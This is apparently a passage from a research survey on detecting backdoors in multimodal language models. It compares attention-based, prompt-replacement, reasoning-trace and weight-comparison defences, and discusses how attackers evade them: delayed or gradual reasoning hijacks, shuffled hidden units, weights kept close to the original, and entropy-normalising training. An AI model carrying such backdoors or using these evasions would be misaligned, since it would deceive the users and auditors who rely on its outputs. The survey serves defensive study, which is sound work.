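PurMM has no false positive rate because it doesn't classify images as clean or suspicious. It removes high-attention tokens from every image. This lowers scores on clean images and affects every user, not just the few per cent whom a detector would flag by mistake. However, users who send a triggered image usually get a proper answer. On ScienceQA, LLaVA's accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.35% to 83.9%.

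The results on InternVL2.5 are much weaker, with nearly a third of triggered IconQA images still producing the attacker's output. Jiang and colleagues also designed PurMM only for small local triggers. On LLaVA, it reduced the ASR to at most 5.8% when the trigger was a logo, two patches, or three patches in random places. If a trigger covered the whole image, there would be no small group of tokens to remove, and removing all the affected tokens would delete the picture.

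Removing image tokens may also help in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and refine it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking certain image tokens neutralises backdoors in these models.

### Replacing the question

CleanSight and PurMM need access to the model's attention, which a company that rents a model through an online interface does not have. Trap on Text, from the group that developed BYE, needs only the model's answers and output probabilities. It relies on a triggered image producing the attacker's answer whatever the user asks. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* used a similar insensitivity to text to find triggered images in CLIP.

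In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace every token of the question with a random one from the model's vocabulary, keep the image, and generate a second answer. A normal model asked how many cats are in a photograph answers "Two cats", but it can't answer sensibly when the question becomes a string of unrelated word fragments. A backdoored model refuses both times if the input contains a trigger.

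The software makes two comparisons. It first checks whether the answers share a phrase of some minimum length. If they do, it compares the model's confidence. It computes the entropy of the output probabilities at each token and averages this over each answer to get H(a) for the original question and H(ã) for the random one. A clean model becomes much less certain when the question makes no sense, so the gap

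|H(a) − H(ã)|

should be large. The software classifies the input as triggered if the answers share a phrase and the gap is below a threshold.

Trap on Text needs less access than the attention methods because it changes the question and observes the effect, whereas they measure inside the model how much the answer depends on the question. It still needs more than the answer text, because calculating exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. An interface that returns probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens would allow only an approximation.

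Rong and colleagues tested patch and blended-picture triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. The defence reduced the ASR from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.3%, and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. With 1% of the training data poisoned instead of 10%, the ASR after defence was 4.8% for patches and 1.7% for blended pictures. The paper does not give a false positive rate. If it counts a flagged clean input as an error, the stable accuracy implies almost no false alarms.

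But the tests make detection easy. Both datasets, ScienceQA and IconQA, consist of questions with short answers, often a single letter, while the attacker's output was a full sentence of refusal. One-letter answers cannot share a long phrase. Captions would be harder, because a clean model might describe the same dog on the same lawn even when the prompt is nonsense. An attacker who wanted the model to answer "B" could also evade the phrase comparison, since one letter is too short to count.

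Rong and colleagues tested an attacker who varies the wording of the refusal, and the ASR after defence was still below 5%, probably because paraphrases of a refusal share some phrases by chance. They also tested a trigger made up of a patch and the word "banana" in the question. In theory, Trap on Text should miss this trigger, because replacing the question removes the word, so the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. But the ASR still fell from 32.0% to 4.5%. The model may have learned to respond to the patch alone, at least for some images. The attack succeeded only 32% of the time even without the defence, so this is a weak test of two-part triggers.

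The second answer doubles the computation for each request, but it doesn't have to double the waiting time, because the company can generate both answers at once.

### The first five tokens of an answer

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, a form of "dual-flow trajectory analysis" that tracks attention and output probabilities while the model writes the beginning of its answer. Like BYE and TCAP, EVO-Detect was designed to filter fine-tuning data, and the paper does not test it on live requests. But it scores each sample separately, so a company could in principle apply it to incoming inputs.

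At each of the first five tokens, the software records how much of the final layer's attention goes to the image, how widely the attention is spread, and how much it has changed since the previous token. It also predicts the token in three ways: from the whole input, from the text alone and from the image alone. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge, gives the difference between these predictions. If D_text is the distance between the whole-input and text-only predictions, and D_image the distance between the whole-input and image-only predictions, the contribution gap is

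g = D_image − D_text.

Suppose a trigger in the image produces a refusal. The image alone gives nearly the same prediction as the whole input, so D_image might be 0.1, while the text alone gives a very different one, with a D_text of 0.8. The gap is then −0.7. A trigger in the question would give +0.7. With a two-part trigger, neither half works alone, so both distances are large and the gap may be close to zero. EVO-Detect therefore also computes

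i = D_text + D_image − D_both,

where D_both is the distance between the text-only and image-only predictions. If the first two distances are 0.8 and D_both is 0.3, i is 1.3.

EVO-Detect compares all these measurements with the medians from 64 clean samples. Noisy or difficult images also produce unusual measurements, so the software examines harmless control samples, such as images with added noise, and counts toward the score only the part of each deviation that exceeds what 90% of the controls show.

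Following several tokens makes a large difference. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA:

| Tokens followed | Trigger in the image | Trigger in the text | Two-part trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
| 7 | 92.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |

After filtering and retraining, the average ASR was 3.3% over four datasets and two models, compared with 44.4% for TCAP and 76.2% for BYE. The advantage over TCAP may be smaller than it appears. In its own study, TCAP had an F1 of 93.4% against WaNet on Qwen3-VL and ScienceQA, but in Huang and colleagues' tests it left an ASR of 81.1% with the same attack, model and dataset. TCAP is sensitive to its settings, which could explain some of the difference.

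An attacker can delay the harmful part of the answer until after the fifth token. When Huang and colleagues used a two-part trigger to delay it by seven tokens, the attack success rate after filtering was 43.3%. Monitoring twelve tokens lowered the rate to 3.3%. But a defender doesn't know how long the delay is, and monitoring more tokens takes more computation.

The full analysis takes about four seconds per sample, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP. This is acceptable for checking a dataset overnight, but many users would notice four extra seconds on every request. The signal may also be weaker on live inputs, because the model has already been trained on the poisoned samples in a training set but usually not on a live image.

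### Sudden turns in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that act within this text. The model first describes the picture correctly and moves towards the right answer. A trigger then makes it write something like "Wait, let me think" and argue for the attacker's answer. Reading the text does not reliably reveal the attack, because ordinary reasoning also contains such corrections.

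CleanSight performed badly on these backdoors, with an AUROC between 0.155 and 0.697 in the main tests, where guessing gives 0.5. A poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain this, because CleanSight's lead author also led this study. CleanSight measures attention at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and these backdoors need not change anything until several sentences into the response.

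Zhang and colleagues instead compare how much a passage changes the model's answer with how uncertain the model was while writing it. Their detector, InertiaGuard, works as follows:

1. At the end of each sentence, add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and read the probability of each answer option. Then remove the words.
2. For every passage of one or more sentences, compute the change between the probabilities before and after it.
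3. Add up the entropy of the model's predictions for all the tokens in the passage.
4. Subtract the change from the total entropy. The result is the passage's belief inertia.
5. Replace the image with a black one, process the same text again, and keep only passages containing at least one token whose prediction depends strongly on the image.
6. Flag the request if the lowest belief inertia among these passages is below a threshold based on 50 clean examples.

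In symbols, the belief inertia of a passage is

H − B, with B = Σ p₂(o) ln(p₂(o)/p₁(o)),

where H is the total entropy, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities of option o before and after the passage. Suppose a question has four options. The model gives B a probability of 98%, C 1% and the other two 0.5% each. After the next sentence, B and C have changed places, which makes the change 4.4. If the sentence has 12 tokens with an average entropy of 0.05, the total entropy is 0.6 and the belief inertia is −3.8. An honest correction might take 40 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3. Its total entropy is 12, so the same change of answer gives a belief inertia of 7.6.

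In theory, honest reasoning should stay above zero. If a model is 90% likely to write a sentence that will make it 98% confident in C, its present probability for C should be at least 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%. More generally, if q is the probability of the passage, p₁(o) should be at least q × p₂(o) for every option o, so B cannot exceed −ln q. When the model always writes its most likely next token, −ln q cannot exceed H. A planted turn breaks this pattern because the model is almost certain to write it, yet still gives the honest answer if stopped and asked just beforehand. Real models don't meet the assumptions exactly, even without a backdoor, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from clean examples instead of using zero.

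InertiaGuard was tested against four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the two datasets used to train the backdoors, its average AUROC was 0.993, and its TPR was 97.2% at a target FPR of 5%. On two other datasets, the figures were 0.979 and 89.5%. The results were almost the same for a logo, a blended picture and the nearly invisible ISSBA pattern, which makes sense because InertiaGuard does not look for the trigger itself.

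If triggers are rare, a false positive rate of 5% would make nearly every alarm false, so InertiaGuard would be more useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely than for refusing them outright.

The closest competitor was a second MLLM, GLM-4.5V, which checked the image, the question and the reasoning for anything wrong. It did almost as well as InertiaGuard on the first two datasets, but on MathVista and MMMU its TPR was only 27% and 44%, compared with 91% and 89% for InertiaGuard. InertiaGuard adds 0.81 seconds to an answer that takes 4.91 seconds, and it runs on the same graphics processor. GLM-4.5V adds 0.14 seconds but needs four more processors.

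The most effective of the study's five adaptive attacks moved the answer gradually over several sentences, which lowered InertiaGuard's AUROC to 0.856 and its true positive rate to 78.4%. The main tests used only multiple-choice questions. In a smaller test with open-ended questions, the detector caught fewer attacks at a low false positive rate, because the probability changes less when a model has no fixed set of wrong answers to choose from.

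### Access, calibration and triggers

| Method | Access needed | Clean data for calibration | Triggers tested | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight | Attention in a few layers, and control of later ones | 200 inputs | Local, whole-image, nearly invisible | Small, but no published timing |
| PurMM | Attention in all layers, and the connector's output | None | Local only | A second pass for every request |
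| Trap on Text | Answers and output probabilities | None | Local, whole-image, image plus word | A second answer |
| EVO-Detect | Final-layer attention, and output probabilities for altered inputs | 64 samples, plus controls | Image, text, two-part | About 4 seconds, tested offline |
| InertiaGuard | Output probabilities for chosen text and a black image | 50 reasoning texts | Local, whole-image, nearly invisible | 0.81 seconds |

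CleanSight has the most relevant evidence for a poisoned connector because its main tests changed only the connector. The other studies used LoRA or broader fine-tuning, which can also alter the language model. However, a company that runs a reasoning model should not rely on CleanSight alone. Trap on Text is the practical choice for a customer without access to the model's internals, at least where normal answers are short.

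The calibration data also has to resemble the company's own requests. A threshold set on holiday photographs may not suit scanned invoices, because the model could attend to them differently. Clean data is easy to collect when a company has years of its own documents, but much harder for a new public service whose users may upload anything.

### Inputs steered to a region of latent space

In Wang and colleagues' connector attack, an altered image produces a fixed sentence by mapping to a small region of latent space. None of the five studies tested such an input, so we can only infer whether their methods would detect one.

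PurMM would probably fail. PandaGPT, one of the two models in the connector study, passes each image to its language model as a single vector, so PurMM would have no groups of tokens to compare. In a model with many image tokens, the alteration could affect all of them, as a blended picture does.

CleanSight has a better chance of catching the triggered input, because it compares attention to the image with attention to the prompt, which is possible even with one image token. It would succeed if the language model had to ignore the user's question to write the attacker's sentence. But the attacker also sends a matching prompt, and if that prompt helps produce the sentence, the balance of attention may look normal.

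The matching prompt also matters for Trap on Text. If the altered image produces the sentence with any prompt, the answer would stay the same when the prompt is replaced, which would expose the attack. If the image produces the sentence only with the right prompt, the answer would change and the method would miss the attack. EVO-Detect could in principle handle both cases because it separately measures the effect of an image that works alone and of an image and text that work only together.

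InertiaGuard is unlikely to help with PandaGPT or NExT-GPT, which normally answer without written reasoning. Even in a reasoning model, the altered image could influence the text from the first sentence, so there would be no sudden change of answer to detect.

A simple first experiment would be to take altered inputs that already activate the backdoor, replace their prompts with random tokens, and count how often the target sentence still appears. A high count would favour Trap on Text, while a low one would leave CleanSight and EVO-Detect as the methods to try next. The experiment should also include altered inputs for a clean connector, because many of those forced the target sentence too.

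## Does comparing a connector's weights with a clean copy expose it?

Subtracting a trusted copy's weights from a suspect connector's takes seconds and requires no images or knowledge of what the trigger looks like. But the result is hard to interpret because harmless tuning also changes the weights.

### Three measures of drift

Wang and colleagues compared each of their poisoned PandaGPT connectors with its clean counterpart. They used three measures of drift:

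1. **Flattened cosine.** Write all the weights of each connector as one long vector, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
2. **Mean row-wise cosine.** Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights that produce one output number. Take the cosine similarity of each row with its counterpart, and average the results.
3. **Relative Frobenius change.** Divide the length of the weight difference by the length of the clean weights, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

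In symbols, the third measure is

r = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖,

where W stands for the clean weights and W′ for the suspect ones. For the image-planted backdoor, the cosines reached 0.998 and r was 0.064. For the audio and text backdoors, the cosines were above 0.97 and r was 0.238 and 0.214. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoors leave only a limited footprint in the weights.

A cosine of 0.97 sounds closer than it is. Suppose the clean weights have length 1, and the change has length r and points at right angles to them. By Pythagoras, the new weights have length √(1 + r²), so the cosine similarity between old and new is

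1 / √(1 + r²).

When r = 0.238, the cosine is 0.973. A change almost a quarter as large as the weights can therefore leave the cosine above 0.97. Assuming a right angle is realistic because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. Other angles make little difference, because the cosine cannot fall below √(1 − r²).

| Backdoor planted with | Relative change r | Cosine at right angles | Lowest possible cosine | Published cosine |
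|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.064 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Audio | 0.238 | 0.973 | 0.971 | above 0.97 |
| Text | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.977 | above 0.97 |

The flattened cosines could have been predicted from the relative changes, so they are no extra evidence of stealth. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so doubling every weight would leave it at exactly 1, even though the relative change r would be 100%.

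The row-wise average can stay high when only a few rows have changed. If an attacker replaced ten of the 4,096 rows in one layer of LLaVA-1.5's projector with unrelated weights, that layer's mean row-wise cosine would still be about 0.998. Microsoft's weight-editing backdoor needed fewer than ten neurons. A defender should look at the lowest row cosines as well as the mean.

### The drift of harmless tuning

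Whether 0.238 is a large change depends on how far the same amount of clean tuning would have moved the weights. If clean tuning usually gives values between 0.05 and 0.30, none of the three connectors stands out, but all three do if it gives values between 0.01 and 0.03. Wang and colleagues compare the poisoned connectors only with their clean originals, so their figures fit either case.

The missing experiment is to tune the same clean connector on the same number of samples, all with correct captions, and repeat this with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The spread of the results would show how much drift is normal.

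Even then, a small difference from the clean copy would not show that a connector is free of backdoors. The image-planted backdoor changed the weights least, yet it succeeded more than 99% of the time with all three kinds of input. An attacker who does the training can also deliberately keep the weights close to the original, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Which pairs of connectors can be compared?

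Comparison is easiest when the file should be an exact copy. The community model GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision, for example, reuses Baseten's projector, so a user can check whether the two projectors are identical. If they differ, someone has changed the file, though perhaps only to save space. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes each weight by at most 0.4%. The image backdoor's relative change of 6.4% is far too large to come from rounding.

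A connector fine-tuned from known weights is harder to judge, because legitimate changes are mixed with any malicious ones. Wang and colleagues measured only connectors of this kind. They also had the correct starting weights, whereas a supplier hiding a backdoor could name the wrong ones or none.

Subtraction fails altogether for two connectors that different people trained from scratch. *ProjLens* gives the formula for a two-layer projector as

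C(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a fixed function that acts on each hidden unit separately. If a developer swaps two rows of W₁, the matching entries of b₁ and the matching columns of W₂, two hidden units change places and the output stays exactly the same. LLaVA-1.5's projector has 4,096 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has about 13,000 digits. Training starts from random weights, so two runs will almost certainly arrive at different orders, and usually at somewhat different functions too.

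The drift measures would then be badly misleading. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal length have a cosine near zero and an r of about √2 (1.41). By r, a clean connector from another developer would look six times as different from the reference as the audio-planted backdoor did.

If the suspect connector was fine-tuned from the reference, a defender can undo a deliberate shuffle of its hidden units. Each row of W₁ should still be very similar to its original and almost unrelated to the reference's other rows, so a program can match the rows and restore their order. Connectors trained independently may not have matching rows. The problem is smaller for a single linear layer such as Gemma 3's, which has no hidden units to reorder.

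### Adapters that ship as weight differences

Researchers have tested weight-based detection much more thoroughly on LoRA adapters for text models. An adapter stores two small matrices, A and B, and their product is the weight difference:

ΔW = BA.

The user adds ΔW to a public base model, so the file already contains the difference from a reference, and the defender doesn't have to find one. The number of rows in A is called the rank, and ΔW has at most that many nonzero singular values.

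Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for each of the four matrices in one attention layer:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of these shares
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest

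They expect a backdoor to be a simple rule that concentrates the update in a few directions. If all 16 singular values of a rank-16 update are equal, each makes up 6% of their sum and the entropy is ln 16 = 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, it makes up 40% of the sum and the entropy falls to 2.30.

The resulting 20 numbers go into a logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), the researchers calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The detectors made no mistakes, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the usual 95% confidence interval still includes false positive rates up to about 7%.

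The test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, asked what happens when the attack is new. Their own detector also uses logistic regression on singular values, but it computes 16 statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. They compared it with a five-number version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector and with *PEFTGuard* (2024), a neural network that reads the raw adapter weights. In each test, they trained the detectors on three kinds of attack and measured the AUROC on a fourth:

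| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The five-statistics detector did no better than guessing, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the published version uses 20 numbers and keeps the four matrices separate. The comparison is also unfair to PEFTGuard, which completed only about three passes over the training data within a 24-hour limit.

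Z-PEFT can fail on kinds of adapter that are missing from its training data. On the kinds it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.999. When the researchers left out AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the adapter's rank during training, the AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263. That is much worse than guessing, because the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

### When random variation exceeds the poison's effect

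*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows the effect of harmless variation most clearly. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The detector measures the size of the update in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, adjusts each size for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation. Poisoned adapters should have a higher standard deviation because poisoning enlarges some updates more than others.

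On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this single number separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1), but the lowest poisoned value was only 1% above the highest clean one. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC fell to 0.645, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried did better than 0.70.

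The failure comes from the random seed, which in these experiments set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of samples to poison. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation on the larger one. On the larger model, changing the seed therefore moved the statistic more than poisoning did, and a clean adapter could score higher than a poisoned one trained with a different seed.

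Thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The one set for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. On a small Llama model, the original statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, while four others had an AUROC of 1. This is weak evidence because the test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A useless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in either direction, so about two of the 19 statistics could be expected to do so by luck.

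These studies also disagree about which features of a weight update reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the update's concentration in a few directions was informative, while its overall size was a weak signal. Lelle found that size was informative on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and that measures of concentration did little better than guessing. Differences in tasks and layers could account for some of the conflict. But both detectors scored perfectly using nearly opposite signals, so each probably relies on features of its own set of adapters, and neither signal can be assumed to hold for connectors.

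### Reading words in the weight difference

A defender can also examine what the weight difference makes the model do, which Petrowitsch and colleagues call model diffing. They take the matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations and subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. They then use SVD to find the leading directions of the difference and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. Their best version, ΔWJ++, estimates how the remaining layers change a direction before it reaches the output.

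The method was tested on 12 backdoor variants in Qwen3.5-4B, half of them trained to leave no trace on clean prompts. For 11 of the 12, the method's first ten words included one that names the hidden behaviour. The next table shows the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word, out of about 72,500, for the backdoor that makes the model bring up whales.

| What is compared | Ordinary backdoor | Trace on clean prompts removed | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading weights tuned |
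|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (ΔWJ++) | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (ADL-J++) | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the trace on clean prompts defeats the methods that run the model on ordinary text, but the weight comparison still works. Shuffling the hidden units defeats the weight comparison, but the methods that run the model still work because its behaviour is unchanged. Tuning only the matrices that read from the stream of activations has the same effect, since ΔWJ++ covers only the matrices that write to it. A defender should therefore use both kinds of method, although an attacker could presumably combine both kinds of evasion.

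These ranks measure the quality of a word list, but an auditor still has to interpret it. The researchers knew to look for whales, whereas an auditor who doesn't know the target would have to notice that "whale" is an odd word for this model to have learned. It wouldn't be odd for a model tuned on marine biology. Poisoned samples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. With a smaller, more realistic share, the leading directions might describe the legitimate task instead.

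### From adapters to connectors

A defender with a clean reference can try the same statistics on a connector's weight difference, but a connector has fewer matrices to measure. LLaVA-1.5's projector has only two weight matrices, too few for a standard deviation like the one taken across 196 matrices to be useful. It also has no attention heads, so Z-PEFT's statistics for each head don't apply. A Q-Former has more layers and has attention heads, so it would suit these methods better.

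The concentration signal is doubtful too, since *ProjLens* found no dominant singular value in the weight differences of its poisoned projectors. An update to a full weight matrix can also spread over thousands of directions, while a rank-16 adapter is limited to 16, so a threshold derived from LoRA adapters would be meaningless for a connector.

Calibration is a larger obstacle. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 labelled adapters for each model family. A connector fits one encoder and one language model, so a defender might have to train hundreds of clean and poisoned connectors for every pair. LLaVA-1.5's connector took 48 GPU-hours to train, so 500 like it would take 24,000. Tuning them all from one finished connector would take much less compute, but would cover only suspect connectors tuned from that same one.

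Word lists are likely to work less well for connectors, because such readings are unreliable in the language model's early layers and a connector's output enters before those layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method looks for triggers by scoring every word in the vocabulary on how strongly it matches the directions that the tuned model learned to read. This is harder to do for image triggers, which aren't words, because nobody can list all possible patches and patterns.

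Monitoring incoming images seems more promising. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Zhong and Raghunathan's method finds the leading directions of the weight difference and flags any input that matches one of them unusually well. On backdoored text models, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false positive rate below 1%. A company could apply the same check to a connector's activations with almost no extra computation. However, *ProjLens* found that the tuned projector shifts every image in a shared direction, so the check would have to rely on how far each image shifts. No one has shown that triggered images reliably shift further than clean ones.

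These detectors have mostly not been tested against attackers who know about them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and Pitzalis and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. *PEFTGuard* reports some tests, in which adding random noise to the weights never got a backdoored adapter past the detector. A gradient-based attack evaded the detector 92% of the time, but it also cut the adapter's accuracy on clean inputs from 97.1% to 44.9% and the backdoor's ASR from 99.9% to 13.9%.

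That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack altered a finished adapter. An attacker who trains with the detector in mind can look for weights that pass the check and keep the backdoor working. Wang and colleagues similarly kept their connectors close to the clean weights, and their backdoors worked well.

### Where can a trusted reference come from?

Digital signatures help when the publisher is trustworthy. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Users can then confirm who released the connector and that nobody has modified it since. Lelle's threat model relies on this kind of protection for the base model, because anyone can verify its public versions by hash.

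A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is clean. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the connector's publisher, so the signature on the poisoned file would be valid. An honest publisher could also unknowingly sign a poisoned connector after training it on data that someone else had poisoned.

Reproducible training provides stronger evidence. The supplier releases the data, code, starting weights and random seed, and someone else repeats the run. The hidden units then start in the same order, so the two connectors can be compared weight by weight. The copies may not match exactly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors can grow during training. Repeating the run several times would show how much variation is normal, which is the baseline that the drift measures need.

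If the supplier's data contains the poison, an exact repeat of the training reproduces the backdoor. But the defender would already have the training samples and could search them with clustering or attention-based filters. A backdoor that the supplier added outside the published procedure would be harder to hide, because the repeated run should produce a connector without it.

The third option is to train a connector. The first training stage of LLaVA-1.5, which trained only the connector, took Liu and colleagues about six hours on eight A100s. That is 48 GPU-hours, or about $96 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The second stage, which tuned the connector and the language model together, took about twenty more hours and would bring the total to 208 GPU-hours, or $416. These figures exclude staff time and failed attempts, and the connector is only as trustworthy as its training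 data.

Training a connector costs more when the language model is larger, because every training step runs through the language model even when its weights stay fixed. A connector for GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, would need far more hardware than one for a 7-billion-parameter model. Companies that use the largest models therefore have the most reason to download a connector, and would also find it the most expensive to replace.

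A connector that the defender trains from scratch is also a poor reference for subtracting weights, because its hidden units will be in a different order. The defender can still compare behaviour by giving both connectors the same images and examining the cases where the language model's answers differ. But a defender who has a trusted connector can usually just use it. Checking the downloaded one is worthwhile mainly when it performs better, perhaps because its supplier had data that the defender lacks.

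## Can a whole model be judged without a trigger or a clean copy?

Suppose a company downloads a complete MLLM and must decide whether to trust it. The company knows of no trigger and has neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model to compare it with. It can still examine how the model handles ordinary images, look for unnatural patterns in the weights, or try to provoke the behaviour it fears. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though mostly on models whose attackers changed more than the connector.

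### Attention on ordinary photographs

*EntropyScan* presents a detector for whole MLLMs that needs no trigger and no poisoned data. It does need a clean reference, the official model with the same architecture as the suspect one. It also needs 200 ordinary photographs. The idea is that poisoned training disturbs the way a model connects images with text, even when no trigger is present. The detector looks for this disturbance in the language model's first layer:

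1. Show a photograph to both models. As each model writes its answer, record how much attention every head in the first layer pays to each image token.
2. Rescale these weights so that they add up to one, compute their entropy, and average it over the heads and the answer's tokens.
3. Repeat this for all 200 photographs. Express every entropy, from either model, as a number of standard deviations from the reference model's mean.
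4. Measure how far each value lies from the reference model's median, ignoring the direction.
5. Compute the AUROC between the two models' distances, and flag the suspect model if it is 0.8 or more.

If the suspect model behaves like the reference, the AUROC is about 0.5. If its entropies follow the same bell curve shifted by a fixed amount, the shift has to be about 1.7 standard deviations for the AUROC to reach 0.8.

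The detector uses Tsallis entropy, which in the chosen version is

H = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p₁ to pₙ are the rescaled weights. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, perfectly even attention gives 0.998. If four tokens receive 90% of the attention, H falls to 0.80. The paper says that this measure is especially sensitive to the many small weights, but squaring makes small weights matter less. The choice still worked better in practice than the Shannon entropy that BYE uses, with an average AUROC of 0.966 instead of 0.931.

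The researchers tested 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones, all tuned with LoRA. Each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored one and differed only in its data. *ProjLens* and the drift measurements by Wang and colleagues lack this control. The comparison method in the table is a version of Activation Clustering that checks whether the two models' image representations fall into separate groups.

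| Attack | Model | TPR, EntropyScan | TPR, Activation Clustering | AUROC, EntropyScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong label | LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 9.4% | 0.852 |
| ShadowCast, misleading story | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.8% | 0% | 0.926 |
| ImgTrojan, jailbreak by hypothetical answer | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 93.8% | 0.987 |
| ImgTrojan, jailbreak by "AntiGPT" role | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 84.4% | 0.998 |
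| VL-Trojan, fixed sentence | Otter, four encoders | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |

Neither method flagged any of the 96 clean models, but the usual 95% confidence interval still allows a false positive rate of almost 4%. VL-Trojan is a weak test because the simpler method also caught every case. ShadowCast, which spreads faint changes over the whole image, is more informative.

Two of the published statistics should be read with care. The paper's F1 scores are plain averages of precision and recall, so Activation Clustering gets 50% for the misleading-story attack although it found none of the backdoored models. The AUROC of 0.852 is too low to describe how well the method separates backdoored from clean models, because a detector that catches 87.5% of backdoored models without a false alarm must have an AUROC of at least 0.875. It may be an average of the scores for individual models.

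Detection was weakest for backdoors that seldom worked. With ShadowCast at a poisoning rate of 0.14%, the detection AUROC was 0.766 and the attack success rate (ASR) was 16.2%. At a poisoning rate of 4.28%, the AUROC was 1.000 and the ASR was 95.2%. The researchers also tested an adaptive attack that trains the model to keep its first-layer entropy normal. The strongest setting they tested lowered the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.813 and the ASR from 80.9% to 70.3%. The researchers interpret this as a sign of resilience, but the backdoor still worked most of the time, and an attacker could train the model more strongly to keep its entropy normal.

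A poisoned connector could also change this entropy, because the first layer computes its attention to the image directly from the connector's output. The shared shift in *ProjLens* moved some patches much further than others, so it might well change the entropy. Wang and colleagues' connectors are less likely to do so, since their training kept the output for clean inputs close to the original. The method cannot work on PandaGPT, because its single image vector always gets all of the rescaled attention, which makes the entropy always zero.

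### Is average entropy a dependable sign?

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by Weimin Lyu, gives a reason to doubt that a whole model can be judged without a trigger or a clean copy. Lyu strengthened backdoors in text classifiers, mainly based on the older language model BERT, by training some attention heads to concentrate on the trigger. Average attention entropy over all heads looked similar across the attacked models, and Lyu concludes that this measure does not expose the attack.

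This does not directly contradict *EntropyScan*. Lyu averaged over every layer of a text model, which can hide a few unusual heads, whereas EntropyScan uses image tokens from one layer and compares them with a clean reference. Lyu also found that when a trigger is present, entropy does fall in the heads whose attention moves to it.

The conflict is greater for clean inputs, where EntropyScan relies on attention being abnormal and the thesis reports that it stays normal. The thesis's evidence is that tokens in clean sentences received an average attention of 0.040 in backdoored models and 0.039 in clean ones. But each token's outgoing attention always sums to one, so the average attention that tokens receive is one divided by the sentence's length in any model. If Lyu averaged over all tokens, as the description suggests, this comparison could not have shown a difference. The question therefore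 remains open for text models, and EntropyScan's controlled tests are the better evidence for MLLMs.

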